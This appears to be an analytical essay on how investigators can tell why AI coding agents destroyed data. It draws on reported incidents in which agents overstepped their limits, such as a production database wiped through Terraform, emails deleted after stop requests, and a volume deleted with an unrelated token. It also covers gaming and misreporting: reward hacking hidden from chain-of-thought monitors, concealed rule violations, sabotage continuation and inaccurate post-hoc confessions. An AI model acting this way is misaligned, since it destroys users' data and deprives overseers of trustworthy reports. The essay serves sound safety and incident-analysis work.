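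Just before running the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only", and just afterwards it reported that production was healthy. Wisp takes this as proof that the agent believed the command was safe. The command itself supports much the same conclusion without relying on the agent's word. It was a comparison, and an agent that meant to destroy the database would probably have used Prisma's reset command, which is designed to wipe one.

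The command also narrows down the false belief. The agent supplied the address through a variable called "PROD", so it apparently knew that this was the production database and was wrong about what the command would do. A clearer label on the database would not have prevented the loss, but a read-only login would have. The login it used came from a settings file that someone had left behind after an earlier debugging session. Wisp calls this file the enabling condition, since it explains how the agent could wipe production but not why it chose that command.

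### A disputed file loss

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move the files in its current folder to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent issued one command to create the folder and another to move everything into it. The files disappeared from the old folder, and the agent couldn't find them anywhere else.

The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* gives Gupta's explanation that the command to create the folder had failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. When someone moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, Windows can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. On this account, each file took the name "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left.

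Programmers on the forum Hacker News found problems with Gupta's analysis. One pointed out that the last file should still have been there under its new name, but the log showed no such file. Another wrote that Windows won't move several files to a single file name and reports an error. A third suspected that the limits on the agent's access outside its project folder had interfered with the commands. They also disagreed with each other, and one insisted that Windows would have created the missing folder. Gupta had acknowledged knowing almost nothing about how the Windows commands worked and using AI to write the analysis.

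This dispute is about where the files went. It has less bearing on why the agent acted, since Gupta had asked it to move the files and it used a command for moving files. Nothing in the sequence of commands suggests that it meant to destroy them. On most of the competing accounts, the agent's mistake was to assume, without checking, that the earlier command had worked.

Investigators can also settle the dispute without running the model again, by entering the logged commands on a computer with the same versions of Windows and Gemini CLI, using files nobody needs. Unlike a model, these commands should do the same thing every time under the same conditions. According to the AI Incident Database, a purported full log is available, which makes this test possible.

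### One command, several readings

Nobody disputes which command caused the damage in the DataTalks.Club case, but people draw different conclusions from it. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code on February 26, 2026 to move another of his sites to Amazon's cloud. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Claude advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure, but Grigorev thought separate setups weren't worth the cost and trouble.

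The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers, databases and networks from a written description. Terraform uses a state file to keep track of what exists. This file was missing, so Terraform ran as if nothing existed yet and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it partway and asked Claude to remove the duplicates. He also supplied the missing state file.

IT Magazine's *Claude Code vernichtet produktive Daten aus zweieinhalb Jahren* reports that the agent began deleting the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool but ran into problems. The Blaze's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* reports that it then wrote "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy". The command removed everything in the state file, including the DataTalks.Club database with two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the automated snapshots. Grigorev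 writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that Amazon's support staff helped restore the database and that the recovery took about 24 hours.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to an error in setting up a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from the duplicates. On that account, the agent acted on a false belief. Varunram Ganesh, a founder in San Francisco, thought the agent had simply obeyed. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt* quotes his summary that Grigorev told Claude to destroy the setup and then complained when it did. The sequence of events in IT Magazine looks more like recklessness, because the agent switched to a much more powerful command when the narrower method ran into trouble.

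All of these readings fit "terraform destroy", because what the command destroys depends on the state file. Before Grigorev supplied the old file, the same command would presumably have removed only the duplicates. To choose between the readings, an investigator needs to know whether the agent had looked at the file and seen that it now covered DataTalks.Club.

The order of events also matters. Terraform normally lists everything it is about to destroy and then waits for approval. If that list was already in the agent's context when it approved the command, it is hard to argue that the agent was mistaken about the target. But if the agent had approved the command in advance, it would have seen the list only after deciding, in the same output that reported the deletion. A reader who sees the list in the log could then wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

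The record makes a hidden hostile aim unlikely, because Grigorev had asked the agent to delete something and the agent announced the command it was about to use.

### Cases where the key record is missing

Amazon disputes a Financial Times report about an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In February 2026 the newspaper reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in December 2025. Kiro reportedly decided to delete the environment and recreate it, which caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, not AI. It blamed a role with misconfigured access and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change.

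Both accounts could be true. A role with too much access explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, just as the forgotten settings file does in Wisp's case. It doesn't explain why Kiro chose to delete the environment instead of trying to repair it. Kiro may have thought that rebuilding was safe, taken the engineer's request as permission, or given no weight to the interruption. The public has only the two sides' conclusions. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the permissions, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Without the request, the commands and their results, there is no good way to choose among these explanations.

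The other case concerns Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta. In late February 2026 she connected an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, to her Gmail account. TechRadar reports that the agent had worked as intended on a small test inbox, but on the real one it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and kept going when she told it to stop. Yue wrote on X that she had asked it to suggest what to delete and not to act until she approved. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she believed the summary had left out that instruction.

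Her explanation is plausible because it accounts for the difference between the two inboxes, and Wang and colleagues later found that an agent with a nearly identical instruction deleted email far more often when its summary had dropped the constraint. But a summary that kept the constraint didn't always prevent deletions. The loss of the first instruction also can't explain why Yue's agent carried on after her new messages. The messages may not have reached the model until it had finished a batch of deletions, or the model may have read them and continued anyway, which would be much more worrying. To distinguish these possibilities, an investigator would need the summary and the exact point at which the scaffold added each of Yue's messages to the prefix.

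### Finding the decisive step

Deletions are easy to confirm. Kirgis and colleagues use database deletions by coding agents as an example of an event so rare that people can check each suspected case by hand. They advise people searching logs for such events to focus on not missing any. It is much harder to find the step where a run went wrong, which may come long before the deletion.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested how well language models can use logs to find the agent and the step that caused a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The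 best method for identifying the step where the decisive error occurred was right only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Models were better at finding the agent when they saw the whole log at once, and better at finding the error when they went through the log step by step.

Current models probably do better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier. A more lasting problem is that whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, and the annotators had only the log to judge that from. A high score would therefore mean that a model agrees with careful readers, who may themselves be wrong.

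Even correctly identifying the step that went wrong may not reveal the agent's motive. In the DataTalks.Club case, the earliest mistake was arguably running Terraform without its state file. Correcting that would have prevented the duplicates, the cleanup and the loss of the database, so someone who wants to prevent a repeat might start there. But that mistake doesn't show what the agent expected "terraform destroy" to delete. Judging whether the agent was reckless requires examining a later step.

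Some of these judgements also need more than the commands. Kirgis and colleagues note that an investigator can identify capable actions from the sequence of steps alone, but needs the full instructions and constraints to say whether an agent cheated. The same is true of recklessness, because a command to delete a folder looks the same whether the user asked for it or had forbidden it ten minutes earlier.

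### Which cases become public

Public reports are a poor sample of what agents do. A deletion becomes news when the loss is large, the victim is willing to talk, and there is a good quotation. The deletions at PocketOS and Replit, for example, are known largely for the confessions the agents wrote afterwards. The developer in the junction case has since deleted the original Reddit post, so most readers now depend on press summaries.

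In the Hacker News thread about Gemini CLI, several programmers mentioned in passing that Claude had deleted their files too. One had asked it to remove a single function, but it removed the whole file. The same programmer posted part of a log in which Claude deleted a file by mistake, noticed, and restored it without help. Most had backups and lost little, so they had no reason to file a report. Nobody has verified these anecdotes, but they suggest that small, recoverable deletions are much more common than the published cases.

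The people telling the story usually have something at stake. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent, and Hindustan Times quotes him as saying he had removed "the last safety layer". The Blaze's headline for the same event was about a rogue AI's disobedience, although the agent had been asked to delete resources. Wisp's account is detailed and first-hand, but it appeared on a marketing blog and recommends a commercial product for logging what agents do.

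Some reports can't be checked at all. *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, accuses the agent of deleting folders that belonged to competing AI tools without being asked. If true, this would be striking evidence that the agent had an aim opposed to the user's. When another user suggested sharing the logs, the poster replied that the machine belonged to someone else.

Incident databases have the same problems and can add others. The AI Incident Database's entry on Gupta's files is based on a single news article. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) has an AI-generated summary that combines accidental file deletion with a security flaw that let attackers steal data. An analyst counting such entries could easily treat an agent's mistake and an attacker's exploit as one event with one cause.

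For these reasons, the share of public cases that look like honest mistakes isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents delete things by mistake. It could be too low, because users probably leave most small mistakes unreported. It could also be too high. If an agent damaged a system on purpose and hid its part in it, the owner might blame a hardware fault or a colleague, and the case would never appear in a list of AI incidents.

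## Reasoning written before the action

Just before the agent in Wisp's case wiped the production database, it wrote "Read-only checks only". Wisp took this as proof that the agent thought its command was safe. Such a sentence is good evidence only if models' written reasoning tends to match what causes their actions. Researchers call how closely the two match "faithfulness". They have measured it mostly with exam questions, because there they can plant one of the causes.

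### Experiments with planted hints

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the researchers infer that the hint changed its answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers for which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

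Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models with six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

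Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and the lowest for any kind was 35.5%. Young classified the same runs by three different methods, and the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on the method.

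A switched answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the switch in that run. Suppose a model picks A in 25 of 100 runs without a hint and in 75 of 100 with one. If the hint never turns an A answer into a different one, a third of those 75 answers would have been A anyway, so in those runs the hint had no influence for the model to report. Researchers can correct the overall rate for this, but they can't tell which runs to exclude.

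*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that leaving out a hint doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. Counting every omission as unfaithful assumes that a model's computation can be written out neatly as a series of steps. On this view, the experiments measure how complete an explanation is, and an incomplete explanation can still be accurate. For example, an agent might correctly report that it thought "orders_old" was a stale copy but omit that an impatient message from the user had made it less thorough.

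Some mismatches can't be explained as omissions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary benchmark questions without planted hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting each with a different argument. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. At least one of those arguments was written to fit the answer. Models trained to reason at length did this less often than others, but still did it sometimes.

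Comparable figures are harder to get for the newest closed models. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's observation that Claude Opus 4 uses clues in the prompt much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all. When a model ignores hints, researchers have few cases to study in which a hint changed its answer.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

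METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that these experiments use the wrong kind of hint. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. A model produces each token in one pass through its network, and each pass can fit only a limited amount of step-by-step work. For anything longer, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model can use a hint such as a professor's opinion without working anything out, so there is no reason to expect the hint to appear in its chain of thought.

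METR tested this by adding a clue to the prompt for maths questions that had whole-number answers and that the model had got wrong in all ten of its attempts. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from simple to complicated. One was an email containing a brainteaser, which the model had to solve and then add 4 to the answer. METR also measured how often a model could decode each clue without writing anything, and classed a clue as requiring reasoning if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less.

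Models used clues of that kind in 21,272 runs. METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and those may have been labelling errors.

This result has limited use for judging motive, because METR counted a run as faithful if the written reasoning contained the steps, even if the model lied about where they came from. In METR's example, a model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then works through the rest of the clue correctly. When METR required models to admit that they were using a clue, they weren't reliable even with complicated clues. An investigator looking at a destructive run might likewise find every step by which an agent located and disabled the backups, along with a false reason for doing it.

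METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the questions and the reasoning without the clues, and asked it to detect which answers came from a clue. It caught 99.3% of them and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It did almost as well when the clue was too simple to need any reasoning, probably because a model that hasn't solved a hard problem has no real solution to show. A short delete command requires no visible working whatever the motive, so the absence of working wouldn't reveal why an agent ran it.

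Even a detector this good would produce many false alarms if deliberate damage is rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 deletions are deliberate, and the detector does as well on deletions as it did on maths. It would flag all 10, but also about 38 of the 990 innocent ones, so roughly four in five flagged deletions would be innocent.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It has little confidence that any leading model fully reports its reasoning, but it thinks a model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about a topic that doesn't appear legibly in its reasoning text. One piece of evidence is that the model did just as well at maths when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording.

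### Which destructive actions need written reasoning

Many of the actions that do the most damage are easy to choose, so METR's result doesn't cover them.

| Destructive action | Does the agent need to write its reasoning down? |
|---|---|
| Deleting a folder or database with one familiar command | No. A model can choose the command without any working. |
| Skipping a check that would have revealed the danger | No. Leaving something out takes no working. |
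| Clearing folders one by one, guided by each result | Often not. The results already in the prefix may be all the agent needs to choose the next step. |
| Working out which backups protect a database, disabling them in the right order, deleting the database and making the loss look like a disk fault | Probably, at some point in the run. |

How hard a command is to write doesn't depend on how much damage it does. Grigorev's agent removed two and a half years of students' work with "terraform destroy", which is no harder to write than a command that removes a test server.

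The models in METR's experiment also had nowhere to write intermediate results except the chain of thought. An agent can put them in files, code comments and the output of its own commands, so an investigator should check those too before concluding that the agent had no plan. Even a complicated plan can have a simple reason. The agent in the table's last row would probably have to write down how the backups fit together, but it wouldn't need to write down why it wanted the database gone.

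### How training changes what a model writes

Developers train reasoning models largely by reward, and a model can learn to get the reward by an unintended shortcut, known as reward hacking. For example, it might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often wrote such plans in their reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack". When OpenAI penalised this, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent.

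Google later measured the same effect by analysing an existing small run in which training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the reward, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change. The analysed run was not part of any production model, so these aren't rates for Gemini 4 Argon itself.

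The change matters to an investigator because it affects how strongly the absence of any mention of hacking suggests that a solution is honest. Suppose half of a set of suspicious solutions are hacks, and honest solutions never mention hacking. If the model mentions its hacks at the rate from the start of Google's run, a solution with no mention of hacking has about a 10% chance of being a hack. At the rate from the end of the run, the chance is about 27%. The investigator would have to know how Google trained the model to tell which figure applies, because the logs could look identical in both cases.

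A monitor's failure to flag a run can be even weaker evidence against a hack when nobody penalises the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared pairs of models trained from the same starting point, one on a faulty reward and the other on the correct one. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the runs in which models hacked the faulty reward. On the same assumptions as before, a run that this monitor didn't flag would still have about a 45% chance of being a hack, so the missing flag would be almost no evidence against one.

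Training can also make models more open about what influenced them. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge the cues that influenced it, then trained it on tasks that rewarded exploiting such cues. After both stages, it acknowledged a cue's influence 94% of the time, compared with 10% for a model trained without the first stage.

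Outsiders seldom know which of these training histories a model has, and its developer may not know either. In 2026 OpenAI used a new automated system to check and found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic's risk report disclosed that in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

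Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI but describes a change that OpenAI's tests could miss. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in only one graded run in 1,000, and the grader penalized the mention each time, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall score for informativeness stayed the same. Someone investigating a rare destructive action is looking for this kind of rare mention.

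Training can also affect a model's written reasoning indirectly. Developers train new models partly on older models' outputs, so a habit of leaving things out can pass from one model to the next. Training aimed at a model's final answers can also change its reasoning. A company's assurance that it never graded the reasoning is therefore useful, but it doesn't rule out these indirect effects.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, such training probably changes a model's tendency to write down thoughts it doesn't need to more than its ability to reason without writing. If so, even an affected model's written reasoning should remain informative about elaborate sabotage, and it would become less informative mainly about the one-line deletions.

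### A stated plan

A written plan to do what the agent then did is the strongest evidence that reasoning can provide. If an agent writes that the database "orders_old" is live, that the user hasn't approved its removal, and that it will delete the database anyway to make room, it is very hard to argue that the agent mistook the database for a copy. Penalties for incriminating reasoning make such passages rarer, so the penalties can't explain why one appears.

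*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* reports a case in which Gemini 3, after an unexpected result from a tool, identified in its reasoning both an explicit rule and a way to comply with it, then broke the rule. It also reasoned about concealing the violation from the user. The log shows that the model had not overlooked the rule.

A plan is better evidence of what the agent set out to do than of why. Macar and colleagues studied models that blackmail someone in a test scenario and found that sentences about self-preservation had very little effect on whether the models went ahead. A reader who saw "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" just before the threat would naturally have taken it for the motive. So an investigator should trust "I will disable the backups first" more than a sentence explaining why, particularly if the commands that follow match the plan in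 detail.

Investigators also have to read the plan in light of what the agent thought was real. If it had written earlier that the server was part of a test, a plan to destroy the data would show that it intended to delete the data, but not that it intended to harm anyone.

### A stated innocent belief

When an agent writes "this is just an old backup" and then deletes a live database, there are three possibilities. The agent may have deleted the database because it believed this, as it appears. It may have written the statement to hide its real reason. Or it may already have been inclined to delete the database, which made it more likely to form a belief that justified doing so. This last possibility is rationalisation, which doesn't require the agent to hide anything.

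Macar and colleagues showed how a hint can influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. They took 40 exam questions on which a hint favouring a wrong answer had influenced a small DeepSeek model, and for each they chose a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first part of that reasoning, and let it continue. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it.

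The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For instance, the word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. Each sentence could be reasonable, and the model could rely on it later, but the argument as a whole was biased towards the answer the hint suggested.

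The pressure to finish a job might affect an agent in the same way. If a disk is full and "orders_old" is the largest thing on it, the agent may be more likely to assume that "old" has its usual meaning of disused, and less likely to check for live connections. It then writes that the database is stale and deletes it. That belief helps cause the deletion but doesn't fully explain it, because without the pressure the agent might have seen the same name and checked. The case therefore falls somewhere between an honest mistake and recklessness. A clear label might still have stopped the agent, or the agent might have found another justification for the deletion.

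The sentence alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Even developers can get this wrong, and Anthropic has had to withdraw a claim about what Claude believed in one incident. *Model Incrimination*, which investigates why agents do concerning things, treats the chain of thought as a rich source of hypotheses to test by changing the agent's environment.

The rest of the transcript can make a stated belief more or less credible. If an earlier command listed dozens of live connections to the database, the agent's claim that it was stale looks like rationalisation or cover. Precautions that only make sense if the agent was sincere make a stated belief more convincing. In the junction case, for example, the deletion script's check for symbolic links supports the view that the agent meant to spare the files outside the old copy. An investigator should also look at where the belief first appears.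 If the agent wrote that the database was stale before anyone mentioned disk space, the need for space can't have prompted the belief.

### Silence

Sometimes the agent's written reasoning leaves out something important, such as the user's instruction not to delete anything. The omission alone doesn't show that the agent had forgotten the instruction or that it was hiding its disregard for it.

A model can notice or suspect something without writing it down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic, using tools for examining a model's internals, found signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its behavioural testing without mentioning this in its reasoning. Noticing that a rule forbids a command, like suspecting a test, requires little reasoning, so a model may also do that without writing it down.

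Deliberate silence is less likely in models that have poor control over what they write in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* covers a study, released alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking, in which reasoning models almost universally failed to steer their own chains of thought. But Cheng reports that Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the most of all. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that when Google's newer model has a motive to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, it often can, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

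Silence in an agent's reasoning is most useful for ruling out an elaborate scheme. If sabotage would have required a lot of planning, and the complete reasoning contains none, the agent probably had no such plan. Silence is much less useful for distinguishing recklessness from an honest mistake, because a reckless agent may not consider the risk, and an agent with a false belief has no reason to mention it. *Model Incrimination* ran into this difficulty with Kimi K2 Thinking, which took shortcuts. The model's reasoning contained no evidence that it thought it was going against the user's wishes, but this absence had other possible explanations, so the researchers could not be confident that it had no such thought.

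### A reasoning segment missing from the log

A gap in the log is different from silence, because the model may have written what the investigator is looking for in the missing segment. If the software lost the segment for reasons unrelated to its contents, the gap is no evidence about the motive. In the earlier example, where half of the suspicious solutions were hacks, silence lowered the chance of a hack from 50% to 10% or 27%, but a segment lost this way would leave it at 50%.

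Investigators first need to establish whether the model reasoned at all. Some services let users limit how much a model reasons. Google Cloud describes a "minimal" setting, not available on Gemini 4 models, that makes the model use as few tokens as possible for reasoning. An encrypted signature in a Claude log shows that the model reasoned, even if the text field is empty. If the log has neither text nor a signature, the model may have acted without reasoning, or the scaffold may have failed to save the reasoning.

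When the logs lack the agent's reasoning, its visible messages are a poor substitute. In Young's experiments, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. The gap may be wider when a model is misbehaving. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes tests in which Claude models continued transcripts that already contained small acts of research sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, and when it did, its output was much more likely than Opus 4.6's to conflict with its reasoning. An investigator who had only the output would have missed the conflict.

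A gap in the log just before a deletion can have an ordinary cause, even though it looks suspicious. The scaffold may have compacted the context at that point, or the user may have switched models. It would be more worrying if the agent had issued a command that removed only its own transcript.

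## Explanations given after the action

People who lose data to an agent usually ask it why. The reply tends to be detailed and apologetic, and newspapers often print it as a confession. The two best-known replies came from agents that deleted databases belonging to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, and to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur. In both cases, parts of the agent's reply can be checked against other records.

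### PocketOS

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the PocketOS deletion to April 24, 2026. Jer Crane, the company's founder, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a login problem during a routine job in staging, a test copy of the company's system. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the cloud provider Railway. To do this, it looked for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

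When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and listed its failings.

| What the agent wrote | What other records show |
|---|---|
| Crane never asked it to delete anything. | Crane agrees. |
| It broke a rule against destructive git commands. | Crane finds the rules it quoted consistent with Cursor's published prompt and his own project's rules. But the deletion wasn't a git command, so the agent was stretching this one. |
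| It didn't read Railway's documentation or check the volume first. | The full transcript would show any such check. Crane mentions none. |
| It deleted the volume to fix the login problem. | Crane and Railway describe the motive in much the same way, but they may have taken it from the agent. |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. | The command contains the volume's ID and doesn't name an environment. That fits a wrong guess, but also an agent that never considered the question. |

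Railway's own account is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms the command and the target, and adds that the token gave access to everything in the account. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Crane had believed that the backups were deleted with the volume, and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records.

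The reply that Crane published doesn't mention the token. This is a serious omission, because the agent's search of unrelated files for a login is probably the best evidence that it was reckless. A reader with only the reply would think the agent just made a bad guess about staging and failed to check it. The reply is most reliable on points that anyone could confirm from the transcript and least reliable on the guess, the only item that could show Crane whether the agent had a false belief about its target.

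### Replit

Fortune reported in July 2025 that Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, which sells a platform for building software, when the agent deleted a live database despite a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval. It also wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty.

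Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, but the explanation that it panicked is the agent's own. To test that explanation, an investigator would have to restate it as a claim about behaviour, such as "this agent is more likely to run destructive commands after a query unexpectedly returns nothing". The log should at least show whether any queries returned empty results just before the deletion. Even if they did, panic would be only one possible explanation. The agent may have concluded that the database was already empty and that rebuilding it would destroy nothing. Masad's remedies included separating development databases from production ones, which suggests that the agent may also have thought it was working on test data.

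The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data himself. Lemkin thought the agent had either made this up or hadn't known what recovery options were available. Calling it a lie would require evidence that the agent had the correct information, such as a page of Replit's documentation in its context. Even if it was an honest error, it should lower our confidence in the rest of the reply, because the agent was wrong about a feature Lemkin could test, and he had no comparable way to check what it wrote about panic.

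### How a model produces an explanation

Suppose the owner of "orders_old" asks the agent, "Why did you delete my database?" The scaffold appends this message to the prefix and calls the model again. With older Claude models, the question starts a new turn, which removes the reasoning that preceded the deletion. The model then writes a reply from the remaining text, as it would write anything else.

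The model has no separate record of the decision to look up. The server recomputes the activations for the earlier text, or loads them from a cache, so traces of the original computation may still be available. But Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that the explanation won't necessarily draw on them. The model could instead work backwards from the action to a plausible story. If the server has removed the reasoning text, the activations for it are gone too.

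*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that healthy people routinely give reasons for their choices that don't reflect how they chose. This is called confabulation, and it differs from lying because the speaker believes the explanation. A false explanation from an agent is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the agent is hiding something.

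The wording of a question also affects the explanation a model gives. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), researchers asked three older models to explain 20 plainly wrong actions by an automated agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. For example, they described mistakes as caution about costs or as following a forecast. The paper attributes this to the framing of the question, which invited a justification.

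When an angry owner asks a model why it acted, the question invites an admission of fault, which the model can produce as fluently as any other explanation. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models guess writers' ages, told them the real ages and asked them to explain their reasoning. The most self-critical model began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and 68 of them contained some form of the word "stereotype". Yet the model that best identified the bias was also the one whose judgements were most affected by it.

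An agent's admission that it guessed may barely help an investigator tell two explanations apart. Suppose an agent with a false belief would write "I guessed" in 90% of its replies to an angry owner, and a reckless agent would write it in 80%. An investigator who thought the two explanations equally likely before reading the admission should then put the chance of a false belief at 53%.

An explanation can still give the investigator new information. If the agent's earlier reasoning remains in the prefix in encrypted form, the model can use it even though the investigator can't read it, so the reply may include facts from that reasoning. This requires asking in the same session, without switching to a model that can't read the encrypted reasoning. A reply can also point the investigator to a relevant line in a log of thousands of steps.

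An agent's answer to why it acted may be only an interpretation of the log if the investigator has all the text that the agent has. One way to check is to give the log to a separate copy of the model, describe it as another agent's work, and ask why that agent acted as it did. If the two explanations match, the comparison gives no evidence that the original agent knew more than a careful reader would.

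### Experiments on introspection

Eftekharizadeh measured how often explanations leave out a known cause. The experiment resembles the hint experiments on written reasoning, except that the models explained themselves only after answering. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this made three small open models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

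An explanation that leaves out the expert may still be connected to the real cause, since the expert's opinion could have influenced it without being mentioned. Eftekharizadeh looked for such an influence inside the models and mostly couldn't establish one. In the most promising case, editing the model's internal representation of the expert's choice had a large effect, but an edit built from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. Eftekharizadeh treats the question as unresolved.

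*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study first released in 2025, found some evidence that models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations a model produces for a word and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The model had been told that this might happen, and was asked whether it noticed an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1 got both right in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never reported one, so these successes weren't lucky guesses.

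In most trials, though, the model failed. In one, where the injected word was "ocean", it denied noticing anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had noticed the word and named it. Its descriptions of how the thought felt may have been invented. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study using a similar test, grades noticing an injection separately from naming it. The distinction could matter for agents too, because an agent might be right that something unusual influenced it but wrong about what it was.

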